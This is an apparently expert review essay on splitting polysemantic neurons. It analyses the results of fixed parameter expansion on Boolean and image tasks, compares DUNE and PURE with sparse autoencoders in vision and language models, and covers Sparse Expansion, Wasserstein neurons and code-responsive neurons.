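The narrowest image classifiers gain 16 to 22 percentage points, but the gains shrink quickly with width. Much of this decline occurs because wider networks are already close to an accuracy ceiling. Dense accuracy on CIFAR-100 levels off just above 79%, presumably near the best this kind of classifier can do with CLIP's outputs. If the ceiling is 79.4%, the random split closes 40% of the gap between dense accuracy and the ceiling at 4 neurons, 32% at 16 and 23% at 32 (calculated from the published accuracies). So the split becomes less effective in wider networks, but less sharply than the raw gains suggest.

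In the Boolean experiments with an embedding and eight neurons, the random split added 6.1 points at four clauses and 7.4 at 32, whereas the gain with fixed inputs levelled off at around 16 clauses. Kong and colleagues suggest that the embedding adapts to the wider layer and makes the layer more robust as features are added.

### Two readings of the tie

Random splits did as well as clustering either because the grouping of inputs does not matter or because the clustering failed to find the right groups. In their abstract, Kong and colleagues take the success of random splits as a sign that precise assignment does not drive the gains, but in discussing the image results, they say that the clustering probably missed the true features. If it did, the tie shows only that one poor grouping does as well as another, and finding the true features could still help.

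Grouping clearly mattered in the Boolean case study with fixed inputs, where the clause-aligned split reached 99.4% and the random split 88.7%. Running the clustering on that same task, where the clauses are known, would directly test the two readings. If the clustering recovered the clauses there and still did no better on images, the case that grouping is unimportant for images would be much stronger.

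The image results are a weak test because the clustering has the least information to use in narrow networks, while splitting hardly helps in wide ones, so a better grouping can add little. Between these extremes, at 8 neurons on CIFAR-100, the Gram split reached 65.7% and the random split 65.9%, a difference too small for me to draw much from.

The tie with a learned embedding has a simpler explanation. The masks there divide the outputs of the embedding, not the variables, and each output can mix all 32 variables. If Eₖᵢ is the weight from variable i to embedding output k, and a sub-neuron has weights wₖ on the set S of outputs it receives, its effective weight on variable i is

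Σₖ∈S wₖ Eₖᵢ.

This can be non-zero for every variable, no matter which outputs are in S. Training can also adjust the embedding after the split, so variables that belong together can reach the same sub-neuron under almost any choice of masks.

The same formula creates a problem for the collision argument. By Kong and colleagues' definition, a neuron covers a clause if its weights on all four literals can be non-zero. When the inputs pass through a learned embedding, every sub-neuron covers every clause. Eight dense neurons have 224 possible collisions between eight clauses, and the 16 sub-neurons of a split with α = 2 have 448. (These counts follow from the definition and are not in the paper.) Yet the split raises accuracy from 80.2% to 85.7%. Splitting can therefore improve accuracy without reducing the number of possible collisions, although the trained weights may still interfere less.

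### The exception, and a dense network that learned nothing

The two splits do differ in one experiment. Kong and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies small filters across a picture, together with the classifier that uses its output. The CNN turns each CIFAR-100 picture into 256 or 512 numbers, and they kept training all of its weights after the split.

| Numbers per picture | Neurons before the split | Dense | Gram split | Random split |
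|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4 | 1.0% | 30.9% | 27.0% |
| 256 | 8 | 14.1% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| 256 | 16 | 48.0% | 50.8% | 50.9% |
| 512 | 4 | 1.0% | 21.7% | 3.7% |
| 512 | 8 | 1.0% | 42.3% | 14.9% |
| 512 | 16 | 13.8% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| 512 | 32 | 50.9% | 52.5% | 52.6% |

With 512 numbers and 8 neurons, the Gram split is 27 points ahead of the random one. But the dense network failed to train, so its weights had no learned features for the clustering to find. It scored 1.0% in every run, which is chance for 100 classes. Eight neurons are enough to do far better, since a classifier of that size reached 57.8% on CLIP's 512 numbers.

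One possible cause is neurons that never fire. This CNN's outputs are never negative, because each is an average of ReLU outputs. A neuron whose negative weights outweigh its positive ones may therefore output zero for every picture. If all eight neurons do this, the classifier gives the same answer for every picture, and no gradient from the training error reaches these neurons or the CNN.

Splitting could restart such a network, and grouping inputs with similar weights would be a good way to split. For example, a neuron with eight inputs of about 1, four weighted +1 and four weighted −2, has a sum of −4 and is silent. Grouping the inputs by weight gives one part a sum of +4, so it fires, whereas giving each part two inputs of each kind leaves both with a sum of −2 and silent. This would explain, without any role for features, why the Gram split does better exactly where the dense network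 is at chance. Kong and colleagues do not test this explanation, but counting the silent neurons before and after each split would test it.

At 16 neurons and 512 numbers, the dense network still averages only 13.8%, while both splits reach about 50%. The dense results have a reported spread of 4.3, so some runs probably trained and others did not. The advantage disappears from 32 neurons on, where the dense network trains normally and no split gains more than 1.7 points.

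### Overlapping masks and DropConnect

Kong and colleagues ran two controls on CIFAR-100 with CLIP to test whether FPE's results depend on its disjoint masks or whether any wide, sparse network would do as well. One control is the version with overlapping masks mentioned earlier, in which each sub-neuron's inputs are drawn independently and then stay fixed.

The other control is DropConnect, an older method that removes a different random set of weights at every training step. At test time it uses all the weights, scaled down to make up for their larger number, so it has more active weights than FPE.

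| Neurons before the split | Dense | Overlapping masks | DropConnect | FPE, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.0% | 32.2% | 50.9% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 54.9% | 65.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 75.1% | 77.1% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 78.9% | 79.4% |

DropConnect did worse than the dense network at every width, though the difference at 4 neurons is well within the spread. So the gain from FPE is not a general benefit of random masking during training. This is unsurprising, because random masking mainly keeps large networks from memorising their examples, and these networks are too small for memorisation to be the main concern. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of width, because DropConnect's masks change at every step and no copy of a neuron can specialise in a fixed share of the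 inputs.

The overlapping masks are the more informative control. They kept all of FPE's gain at 4 neurons, 88% of it at 8 and 68% at 16 (calculated from the table). Kong and colleagues conclude from this comparison that disjoint masks are what matters, "not widening alone". This fits the networks with 32 or more neurons, where overlapping masks did slightly worse than no split at all. In the narrow networks, where FPE's gains are large, most of the improvement came without disjoint masks. Disjoint masks added about one percentage point at every width from 8 to 32.

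The source of that point is also uncertain. Both kinds of mask have the same expected number of collisions, so that number can't explain it. Inputs that reach no sub-neuron don't explain it either, because the control does well in the four-neuron network, where some inputs are lost, and badly in the 32-neuron network, where in practice none are. With α = 2, an input misses all eight sub-neurons of the four-neuron network with probability (1/2)⁸, which affects about 2 of the 512 inputs. In the 32-neuron network, the probability is (1/2)⁶⁴.

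The loss of trained weights is a better candidate. When the two copies of a neuron draw their inputs independently, about a quarter of the original weights survive in neither copy and another quarter survive in both. Disjoint masks keep each weight exactly once. These shares, like the probabilities above, follow from the procedure at α = 2, before pruning. A wide dense network is already accurate, so losing a quarter of these weights should lower its accuracy, while a narrow network has less accuracy to lose.

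Training networks with both kinds of mask from random weights would separate this effect from any benefit of disjointness during learning. Golubeva and colleagues trained wide, sparse networks from scratch and found gains with random masks that were not disjoint, so such gains evidently don't always require disjointness.

### More classes at the same width

Kong and colleagues also varied the number of features in a more realistic setting by training on 40, 60, 80 or 100 of the CIFAR-100 classes, with α = 4. Each larger set contains the smaller ones. The table shows the percentage-point gain from a random split, calculated from the published accuracies.

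| Neurons before the split | 40 classes | 60 classes | 80 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 15 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With the number of classes fixed at 100, the gain falls from 5.9 to 0.9 points as the network widens. If the number of classes instead grows with the network, at four per neuron, the gains are 0.8, 2.3, 1.3 and 0.9 points. These gains fluctuate but do not fade, which is what Kong and colleagues expected if the ratio of features to neurons determines the benefit.

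At 10 neurons, the random split removes 4% of the dense network's errors with 40 classes and 16% with 100. The dense network makes more errors when there are more classes, but that alone does not explain the trend, because the share of errors removed also rises. This rise is the best evidence outside the Boolean tasks that the demand for features matters.

Adding classes also adds training pictures, so the task with 100 classes has 2.5 times as many examples as the one with 40, and a network makes correspondingly more updates per epoch. The split also has to prune a larger share of the weights, about 33% instead of 18% by the counting formula given earlier. Using the same total number of pictures for each set of classes would remove the difference in training examples and updates, but not the difference in pruning.

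### What the split is worth in weights, and in deeper networks

At α = 4, randomly splitting a 32-neuron network into 128 parts matched a dense network with about 1.2 times as many weights. Every neuron in this classifier has 512 incoming and 100 outgoing weights, so the split helped about as much as adding six ordinary neurons. Narrower networks gained proportionally more. Interpolating between the dense results suggests that splitting an 8-neuron network matched a dense network of at most 13 neurons.

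Kong and colleagues split networks of five, seven and nine layers on CIFAR-100 with α = 2 and averaged 30 runs. The improvements relative to dense accuracy were mixed across depths.

| Neurons per layer before the split | 5 layers | 7 layers | 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 34% | 104% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 11% | 8.7% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

The accuracy of a nine-layer network doubled, but very narrow and deep networks are hard to train, and a relative figure does not show how poor the dense network's accuracy was. At a width of 8 neurons and the same expansion factor, the five-layer network gained only 2.6%, while a network with a single hidden layer gained about 15%.

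The gain on ImageNet-1k is even smaller, at 0.1 points. That network has 16 neurons for 1,000 classes, or about 62 classes per neuron, compared with 25 in the four-neuron CIFAR-100 network. If only the ratio of features to neurons mattered, splitting should have helped a great deal.

The placement of the new neurons probably explains this result. In deeper networks, FPE widens every other hidden layer and leaves the final classification layer unchanged, so the layer just before the 1,000 outputs presumably stays narrow, and all the information that distinguishes the classes must still pass through it. The result does not refute the interference explanation, but it suggests that splitting helps mainly when it widens the bottleneck layer.

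Letting the masks change during further training had a smaller effect. These masks did better than fixed ones by 4.5% at 4 neurons, 1.9% at 8 and 0.5% at 16, and improved on the dense network by 53%, 14% and 3.0%. But in the main CIFAR-100 results, fixed random masks already improved accuracy by 57%, 14% and 4.4% (calculated from the accuracies). The two experiments must have had different baselines, so changing masks can only be compared with the fixed masks from the same experiment.

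With 8 neurons and α = 2, the 2:4 pattern that current hardware supports reached 61.67%, compared with 61.92% for unrestricted masks. The dense network in this comparison reached 53.89%, about four points below the network of the same width in the main results. That difference is half the size of the gain from splitting, so a reader who combines numbers from different tables could easily mistake it for an effect of the method.

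### Interference, width or easier training

Kong and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced interference between features, but width alone predicts much the same pattern. If each of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes counts as one feature, the lower bound on total squared overlap for n features and m neurons, n(n − m)/m, is 2,400 for 4 neurons, 1,150 for 8, about 56 for 64, and zero for 100 or more. Doubling the number of neurons should therefore help a great deal at 4 and very little at 64, as it did. For a given number of features, the bound depends only on the number of neurons and not on how the masks divide the inputs, so it predicts a benefit from overlapping masks too. This explanation still relies on superposition, but it gives no special role to disjoint masks or to clauses that collide in a neuron.

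Split networks may also do better because they are easier to train. The clearest sign of this is the CNN that never got beyond chance, and a weaker one is the variation between runs. With 3 neurons on FashionMNIST, the reported spread was 6.5 points for the dense network and about 2 for the split ones. With 4 neurons on CIFAR-100, it fell from 3.8 to 0.7 after a random split. Some dense runs evidently went much worse than others, and part of the average gain may come from avoiding such runs. Comparing the best dense run with the best split run at each width would show how much of the gain remains without them.

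Cosine similarity does not help choose between these explanations. Random splits lowered it on CIFAR-100 at every width tested, but masks lower it even without learning. The reduction also persisted in wide networks, where accuracy hardly changed.

A similar dispute arose over a toy model that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. This looked like a benefit of superposition, because the model's loss was below 0.0833, the loss from computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the model's design had accidentally mixed other inputs into the target answers. The advantage grew with the strength of this mixing, up to a point, and vanished when they removed it. A model trained with the mixing also lost its advantage as soon as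 they trained it further on clean answers.

That result does not transfer to FPE, whose tasks have no such mixing, but the method of varying one suspected cause while holding everything else fixed would transfer. For FPE, this would mean changing only how much the features overlap, while keeping the number of neurons, the number of weights and the starting point the same. Of the existing experiments, including those on images, the Boolean comparison of clause-aligned and random splits comes closest, although it changes coverage along with overlap.

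*Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Hollard and colleagues of CNNs with fewer than 1.5 million parameters. In these networks, narrow layers increased interference and limited accuracy, and redesigning those layers improved results on ImageNet. This makes it more plausible that interference reduces accuracy in real image networks.

However, disjoint connections are not always better. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders that connect each learned feature to only some of a layer's activations, including in Pythia-70M, a small language model. One control kept the number of connections per feature the same but sorted the connections into disjoint blocks and assigned each feature to a block. It showed that sparsity alone did not explain the method's efficiency, and that when features had many connections, variety in those connections determined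 whether the features stayed in use. FPE keeps some of this variety because its masks are disjoint only among copies of the same neuron and can differ between original neurons.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of FPE or a test of it in a transformer. The closest work on language models is an earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Wasserstein Distances* (2024), which also tries to disentangle polysemantic neurons. It sorts a layer's inputs into groups and uses a different sparse version of each neuron for each group. These versions kept their accuracy better when the researchers removed weights without retraining. But this method divides the examples a neuron receives, while FPE divides the neuron's incoming weights, so the 2024 result does not show that FPE would work in a language model.

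The image results make it hard to predict how much splitting would help a transformer. The classifiers that gained most had 3 to 8 hidden neurons reading hundreds of inputs, while the corresponding layers in a transformer usually have several times more neurons than inputs. In width alone, a transformer is closer to the wide classifiers that gained almost nothing. But it probably also represents far more features than these classifiers, and Kong and colleagues expect splitting to help whenever features greatly outnumber neurons.

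## Splitting a trained neuron without changing the network's output

Fixed parameter expansion splits neurons to make a network more accurate. Researchers who want to understand a trained network instead split a neuron to separate its features while keeping the network's outputs exactly the same. This kind of split can't improve accuracy, but it needs no retraining, so researchers have been able to try it on transformers.

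### Telling concepts apart by their inputs

Suppose a neuron fires for both dogs and violins. If these concepts have nothing to do with each other, different neurons in the layer below should be driving it in the two cases. It is easy to see which ones, because a neuron's weighted sum has one term per input. For incoming weights w₁, w₂, … and inputs q₁, q₂, …, the terms form the neuron's contribution vector

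c = (w₁q₁, w₂q₂, …).

These entries and the bias add up to the neuron's value before any nonlinearity such as ReLU. The contribution vectors for pictures of dogs should point in roughly one direction, and those for pictures of violins in another.

In *PURE* (2024), Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues split neurons in the second-to-last layer of several ResNet image classifiers. For each neuron, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most, calculated how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to each activation, and used k-means to sort the pictures into two groups by these contributions. One neuron's pictures separated into hairy dogs and mazes. Pictures within each group were more alike, as measured by CLIP, than when the researchers clustered them by the layer's activations. Those activations reflect everything in a picture, including objects the neuron ignores. For example, one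 neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but a boat or aeroplane could make the layer's activations differ between two of its pictures.

The two parts of a neuron in PURE are only "virtual". PURE leaves the weights unchanged and assigns each new image to the group whose contributions it most resembles. This helps a person interpret the neuron, but it creates no separate unit to inspect or switch off. Related work on language models also creates no separate units. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, clustered the products of weights and inputs for neurons in GPT-2 small and found tighter groups than with the inputs alone. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, used several language-model agents to break one description of a neuron into several more precise ones.

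In 2025, Hesse and colleagues split neurons in convolutional networks into real sub-neurons by rearranging the weights, without changing the networks' outputs. According to *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), their method needs class labels and leaves a residual neuron that is hard to interpret. Hesse also worked on DUNE, short for "disentangling units with no error", which needs no labels and leaves no residual neuron.

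### How DUNE divides the weights

DUNE starts by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most. In a vision transformer, each input is a token that represents a small patch of a picture. For their main experiment, Bağcı and colleagues sampled two random tokens from every ImageNet training picture and used the 400,000 with the highest activations. That is about a sixth of the sampled tokens, many more than the handful of extreme examples that people usually look at.

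DUNE then calculates the contribution vector for each of these tokens and scales it to length 1, so that only the pattern of contributions matters, not their strength. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN finds dense clusters among the vectors. Unlike k-means, it does not need the number of clusters in advance and can leave ambiguous vectors unassigned. Each cluster's direction is the average of its vectors, with more weight on those that clearly belong. If HDBSCAN finds only one cluster, DUNE does not split the neuron.

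Each cluster then becomes a sub-neuron, and DUNE has to decide which sub-neuron receives each incoming weight. Let rⱼ be the entry of a cluster's direction for input j. A set S of clusters wins that input if

ρ × (smallest |rⱼ| in S) > (largest |rⱼ| outside S),

where the margin ρ lies between 0 and 1. DUNE looks for the smallest set of top-scoring clusters that meets this condition and divides the weight equally among its sub-neurons. If no set wins, all the sub-neurons of the neuron share the weight equally.

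For example, take a neuron with weights (2, 3, 1), two clusters with directions (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.4), and ρ = 0.5. (This example and the other small calculations below follow from the definitions and are not findings of the paper.)

| Input | Weight | Test | First sub-neuron | Second sub-neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, more than 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, more than 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
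| 3 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, less than 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sub-neurons have weights (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 3, 0.5), which add up to (2, 3, 1). DUNE divides the bias in proportion to each sub-neuron's average share of the weights, which here is one half.

Suppose the bias is −2 and the inputs are (1, 0, 1). The original neuron's value is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. The first sub-neuron's value is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the second's is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so together they also sum to 1. The same holds for any input, because the sub-neurons' weights and biases add up to the originals.

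The sum has to come before the nonlinearity. If each sub-neuron first passed through a ReLU, the −0.5 would become 0 and the total would be 1.5. FPE applies a ReLU to each sub-neuron separately, which is one reason it changes the network's function.

DUNE does not keep the number of non-zero weights fixed either. In the example, three such weights become four, and each sub-neuron has its own copy of any weight they all share.

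The method works well only if the layer below already partly separates the concepts. Suppose a neuron has two inputs and its clusters point in the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). At ρ = 0.5, neither input is assigned to a single cluster, so the sub-neurons are identical halves of the original. At ρ = 0.8, each sub-neuron gets one input to itself, but 43% of the contribution from an example in the first cluster still goes to the wrong sub-neuron. HDBSCAN could distinguish these clusters, but no assignment of the two shared inputs would separate them. This problem may be common if the layer below is in superposition.

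### Coherence and accuracy in a vision model

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on the last layer of DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer from Meta trained without labels. The layer has 768 neurons with 3,072 inputs each, and DUNE split each neuron into about eight sub-neurons on average. They compared the result with several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE), which approximate the layer's activations with a learned dictionary of features.

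They used three measures of how monosemantic a unit is. The coherence score is the average similarity between the network's own representations of the 100 pictures that activate the unit most, with more weight given to stronger activations. The prediction score measures how well the presence of a single concept, used to describe the unit, predicts the unit's activation on new pictures. Finally, three vision-language models compared pairs of units from different methods, with nine pictures for each unit, and chose the more coherent one.

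| | Coherence | Prediction | Comparisons won | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 43% | 84.3% |
| DUNE | 64.85 | 34.1 | 67% | 84.29% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.92 | 31.8 | 57% | 82.86% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 56% | 81.26% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 27% | 84.27% |
| Vanilla SAE | 19.3 | 10.8 | 35% | 77.63% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78% | 78.28% |

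DUNE has the same accuracy as the original network by construction, so its accuracy confirms that the code works but doesn't measure the quality of the split. The SAEs had to trade accuracy against feature coherence. The JumpReLU SAE lost almost no accuracy, but its features were less coherent than the original neurons. The Matching Pursuit SAE had the most coherent features of any SAE but lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

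DUNE's lead is largest on coherence. On the prediction score it is only about one point ahead of the Archetypal SAE, and the judges preferred Semi-NMF, an older method that factorises the activations and loses six points of accuracy. The coherence score is computed from the network's own representations, which biases it toward methods that group pictures the network already represents alike. Clustering the activations directly raised coherence to about 80, but the judges preferred DUNE's sub-neurons to the clusters, which also had lower prediction scores.

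A control with random groups of weights gives better evidence that the clusters matter. It also split each neuron into eight sub-neurons, but their coherence was 35.7, slightly below that of the original neurons, and their prediction score was only 13.4. Increasing the number of units therefore does not by itself make them easier to interpret. In the image experiments with FPE, random splits did about as well as clustered ones, but those experiments measured accuracy after retraining, and a sub-neuron with random inputs can be useful to a network without having a clear meaning.

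The choice of ρ mattered less. DUNE tries 20 values for each neuron and keeps the one that makes each sub-neuron respond most to its own cluster and least to the others. In a separate test with about four sub-neurons per neuron, this procedure gave a coherence of 62.7. Using one fixed value for all neurons gave between 61.9 and 64.5 for values up to 0.95, so the search did little for coherence. At ρ = 1, where the top-scoring cluster takes every weight unless there is a tie, coherence fell to 50.1.

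DUNE's results against SAEs varied across networks. In a vision transformer trained with labels, DUNE had the highest coherence and the judges ranked it first, although the Archetypal SAE had a slightly higher prediction score. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, DUNE's prediction score was 18.5, compared with 18.2 for the original neurons and 33.0 for the Matching Pursuit SAE. On DINOv2, all four SAEs had higher prediction scores than DUNE when DUNE made only about four sub-neurons per neuron. DUNE's reconstruction is exact for any linear layer, but its gain in interpretability does not seem to carry over reliably.

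DUNE gave fairly stable results. Over three runs on the same data, its sub-neurons had an average similarity of 91.7%, compared with 86.9% for the Archetypal SAE and 13.3% for the vanilla SAE. The comparison favours DUNE somewhat because the SAEs started from different random weights each time, while DUNE has no random starting point and varied only through small numerical differences in the clustering.

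Splitting this one layer took 26 to 30 hours on a single GPU, though Bağcı and colleagues say they did not optimise the code. Afterwards, the network needed about 17% more time and 15% more memory to process a batch of pictures.

### What the later layers receive

One objection is that DUNE leaves the polysemanticity in place. The network adds the sub-neurons back together before the next layer, so that layer receives the same mixed signal as before.

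The neuron with a weight of 1 on all the variables of two clauses and a bias of −11.5 is an example of the problem. Suppose that DUNE gives each sub-neuron one clause and half the bias, and that true variables have the value 3 and false ones 0.

| True variables | First sub-neuron | Second sub-neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four of the first clause | 6.25 | −5.75 | 0.5 |
| Two of each clause | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

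One can tell from the sub-neurons that only the first input completes a clause. But they sum to 0.5 for both inputs, so the network still misfires on the second, and in this sense DUNE describes the polysemanticity but doesn't remove it.

The sub-neurons can still be useful if changing one affects only its own concept. Bağcı and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-OneVision, a model that writes captions for pictures. They tried to remove one object, such as a cake, from a caption while keeping the others. To find the relevant sub-neurons, they asked the model whether the picture contained a cake and estimated how much each sub-neuron pushed the answer towards "Yes". They then changed the activations of the highest-scoring ones and had the model write a new caption. They did this for 2,955 picture-object pairs, using the sub-neurons, the original neurons and SAE features.

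Each method has many possible settings, so it is fairest to compare those that removed the target object about equally often.

| Units changed | Target object removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 55.4% | 41.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 52.9% | 60.4% |
| DUNE sub-neurons | 54.1% | 67.0% |

At this level of removal, DUNE kept far more of the other objects than the original neurons did, and somewhat more than the best SAE. Even DUNE's best setting overall, by the product of the removal and retention rates, removed the target in only 69.1% of cases and kept only 56.3% of the other objects.

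This is good evidence that the sub-neurons isolate something real, but later layers can't treat them differently, because lowering either one by 1 lowers the same sum by 1. Sub-neurons have an advantage because setting one to zero removes only the part that came through its own share of the weights, while setting an original neuron to zero removes everything it carries. If that share of the weights mostly detects cakes, the change will be large when there is a cake and smaller when there isn't. DUNE therefore gives researchers finer control over the network.

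Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that this control has limits. The sub-neurons' activations are dense and partly negative, so a sub-neuron is rarely inactive when its concept is absent. In the first row of the Boolean table, switching off the second clause's sub-neuron raises the sum from 0.5 to 6.25, even though the clause is false and the sum should not change. SAE features avoid this problem because most of them are zero on any given input.

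DUNE also splits every neuron independently, so sub-neurons of different neurons may represent the same concept. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees, each feature appears once in each neuron after splitting. Removing a concept would then require finding all its copies. Merging or deleting duplicates would make the result easier to read, but Bağcı and colleagues point out that pruning them would break the exact match with the original network.

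The method so far covers only linear layers and the simplest kind of convolution, which combines channels at a single position. Extending it to attention heads, which move information between tokens in a transformer, remains future work.

### Sub-neurons in language models

In an appendix, Bağcı and colleagues applied the same procedure to Google's Gemma 3 270M and Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B, two small language models. They split each neuron into about 25 sub-neurons on average, far more than in the vision models. The split left the models' next-token predictions unchanged. The four SAEs they trained for comparison on layer 16 of Gemma reproduced 94% to 96% of the variance in the layer's output.

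The scores for interpretability on that layer were mixed.

| | Original neurons | DUNE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation predicts whether the unit is active | 62.1 | 75.9 | 80.7 |
| Judge finds the passage that does not belong | 20.3 | 20.8 | 32.3 |
| Text encoder tells active passages from others | 66.9 | 69.5 | 84.7 |
| Explanation predicts how strongly the unit responds | 1.5 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

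The second row is the most discouraging, because the sub-neurons were hardly easier to recognise than the original neurons. In this test, the judge sees four passages that activate the unit and one that does not belong, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

Bağcı and colleagues attribute much of this to the threshold at which a test counts a unit as active. The first test in the table sets it at 1% of the unit's highest activation, and a DUNE sub-neuron responds at least weakly to a lot of text. When they raised the threshold to 25%, DUNE's score in that test rose to 85.5, the best of any method at that level. With a threshold of 75%, the judge identified the odd passage out 38.3% of the time, though one SAE still did better, at 42.6%. DUNE's strong responses therefore seem to have a clearer meaning than its weak ones. This is a limitation for anyone who wants to know everything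 a sub-neuron does, because the weak responses also go into the sum that the next layer receives.

The rankings changed again in layer 13 of the Gemma model, where DUNE no longer ranked first on predicting the strength of responses, and in the Qwen model, where the text encoder did slightly worse with DUNE's sub-neurons than with the original neurons.

Some neurons still split into sub-neurons with very different descriptions. One neuron in layer 16 had the automatic description "mathematical limits and infinity", but it also responded to text about a restaurant. DUNE split it into 24 sub-neurons, and the evaluation sampled six. Their descriptions included sports statistics, copyright notices, mathematical notation and public class definitions in code. Another neuron had one sub-neuron for the opening lines of scripts, one for HTML tags and one for discussions of the Middle East. A language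 model wrote these descriptions from a few examples, and nobody has tested whether the code-related sub-neurons help the network process code.

### Separate weights for separate inputs

DUNE runs all its sub-neurons on every input. Sparse Expansion, an earlier method from the laboratory behind FPE, instead divides the inputs (Sawmya, Kong and colleagues, 2025, *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*).

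The method uses k-means to sort a layer's inputs into clusters, usually 16, and makes a copy of the layer's weights for each cluster. The copies start out identical, so splitting alone does not change the network's output. A pruning algorithm called SparseGPT then removes weights from each copy while keeping it as accurate as possible on its own cluster. When the model runs, each input goes to the copy for the nearest cluster. All the error in the output comes from the pruning.

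The researchers suspected that losing weights does the most harm to neurons that have to give very different outputs for similar inputs, which they called highly entangled. To measure entanglement, they took pairs of inputs and divided the difference between the neuron's outputs by the difference between the inputs, after putting both on a common scale. The average of these ratios is the neuron's "mapping difficulty".

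They found that a simpler measure correlates closely with it. Most neurons have weighted sums that roughly follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, but a few have very irregular ones. After scaling a neuron's outputs to mean 0 and variance 1, one can measure how far they are from a Gaussian by the Wasserstein distance

W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz,

where F⁻¹(z) is the value below which a share z of the neuron's outputs lies, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the same for the Gaussian. In Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, a typical neuron had a distance of 0.050 and an irregular one had 0.524. Sawmya and colleagues call neurons with the largest distances "Wasserstein neurons".

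These neurons matter greatly to the model. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers pruned 3% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that resembles the networks in the FPE experiments. Pruning Wasserstein neurons damaged the model much more than pruning random ones, and more than pruning those with the largest weights, the highest average outputs or the most variable outputs. Removing at least 95% of the Wasserstein neurons' weights made performance on tests of general reasoning and mathematics collapse, while doing the same to random neurons did not.

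Sparse Expansion recovered much of the loss. With 16 copies of the pruned neurons, the model improved far more when they were Wasserstein neurons than when they were random ones, though pruning random neurons had also done less damage. In one layer of Pythia-1.4B, another language model, the researchers measured the Wasserstein distance again within each cluster. Among the 10% of neurons that were most irregular at the start, the distance fell in 98% of cases, typically by 42%. Mapping difficulty fell in 96% of them, but typically by only 9%. Each cluster's copy therefore behaved more regularly than the original neuron, but it still had to separate many similar inputs.

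It is less clear that this has much to do with polysemanticity. A neuron with a single feature can have an output that is very far from Gaussian. If the feature is present in half of the inputs, and the neuron has one value when it is present and another when it is absent, the Wasserstein distance is 0.54 (calculated from the formula). This monosemantic neuron would count as slightly more entangled than the irregular neuron in Llama-2-7B. But a neuron that adds up many independent features of similar strength has a nearly Gaussian output and a distance close to zero. The measure works well for finding neurons that are hard to prune, but it doesn't show how many features they have.

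The extra copies also make it hard to say how much of the recovery comes from separating the inputs. If each of 16 copies keeps half of its weights, the layer stores eight times as many weights as the original, even though it uses only one copy for each input. Sparse Expansion beat three ordinary pruning methods at 50% sparsity in Pythia models of every size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but those methods store only one copy. Sawmya and colleagues present Sparse Expansion as a way to study entangled neurons, and say it is probably impractical without a way to reduce its memory use.

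## Sparse weights and dictionary features in models of program code

More is known about the features of source code than about those of photographs, but less than about those of Boolean formulas. A parser can identify exactly which tokens of a Python program lie inside a string, a list or a condition. Researchers can compare neurons with these reliable labels, although a language model may well use different categories from the parser.

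### Neurons that respond to code

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for features in the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on a mixture of text and source code. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether a feature is present, and limited each probe to a few neurons. If a one-neuron probe does well, that neuron's activation indicates whether the feature is present, at least on the test data.

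Some neurons specialise in one programming language. One neuron in the billion-parameter model fires on the word "return" only when the surrounding code is Go, although many languages have that keyword. Most of these context neurons are in the middle layers. Setting one to zero made the model's predictions worse in that neuron's context and hardly changed them elsewhere. The size of the effect depended on the size of the model. Setting a neuron that responds to French text to zero raised the loss on French by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest.

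Many neurons in the early layers respond to unrelated patterns. One in the smallest model responds to "prime factors", the fragment "International Coven" and many other sequences. The model can still distinguish these sequences by combining several such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that all respond to "social security" but have few other triggers in common. The sum of their activations separated this phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. The weight codes that Adler and colleagues found in Boolean networks work similarly. Word sequences suit this scheme because two different sequences of the same length can't end at the same token, so their features never occur together.

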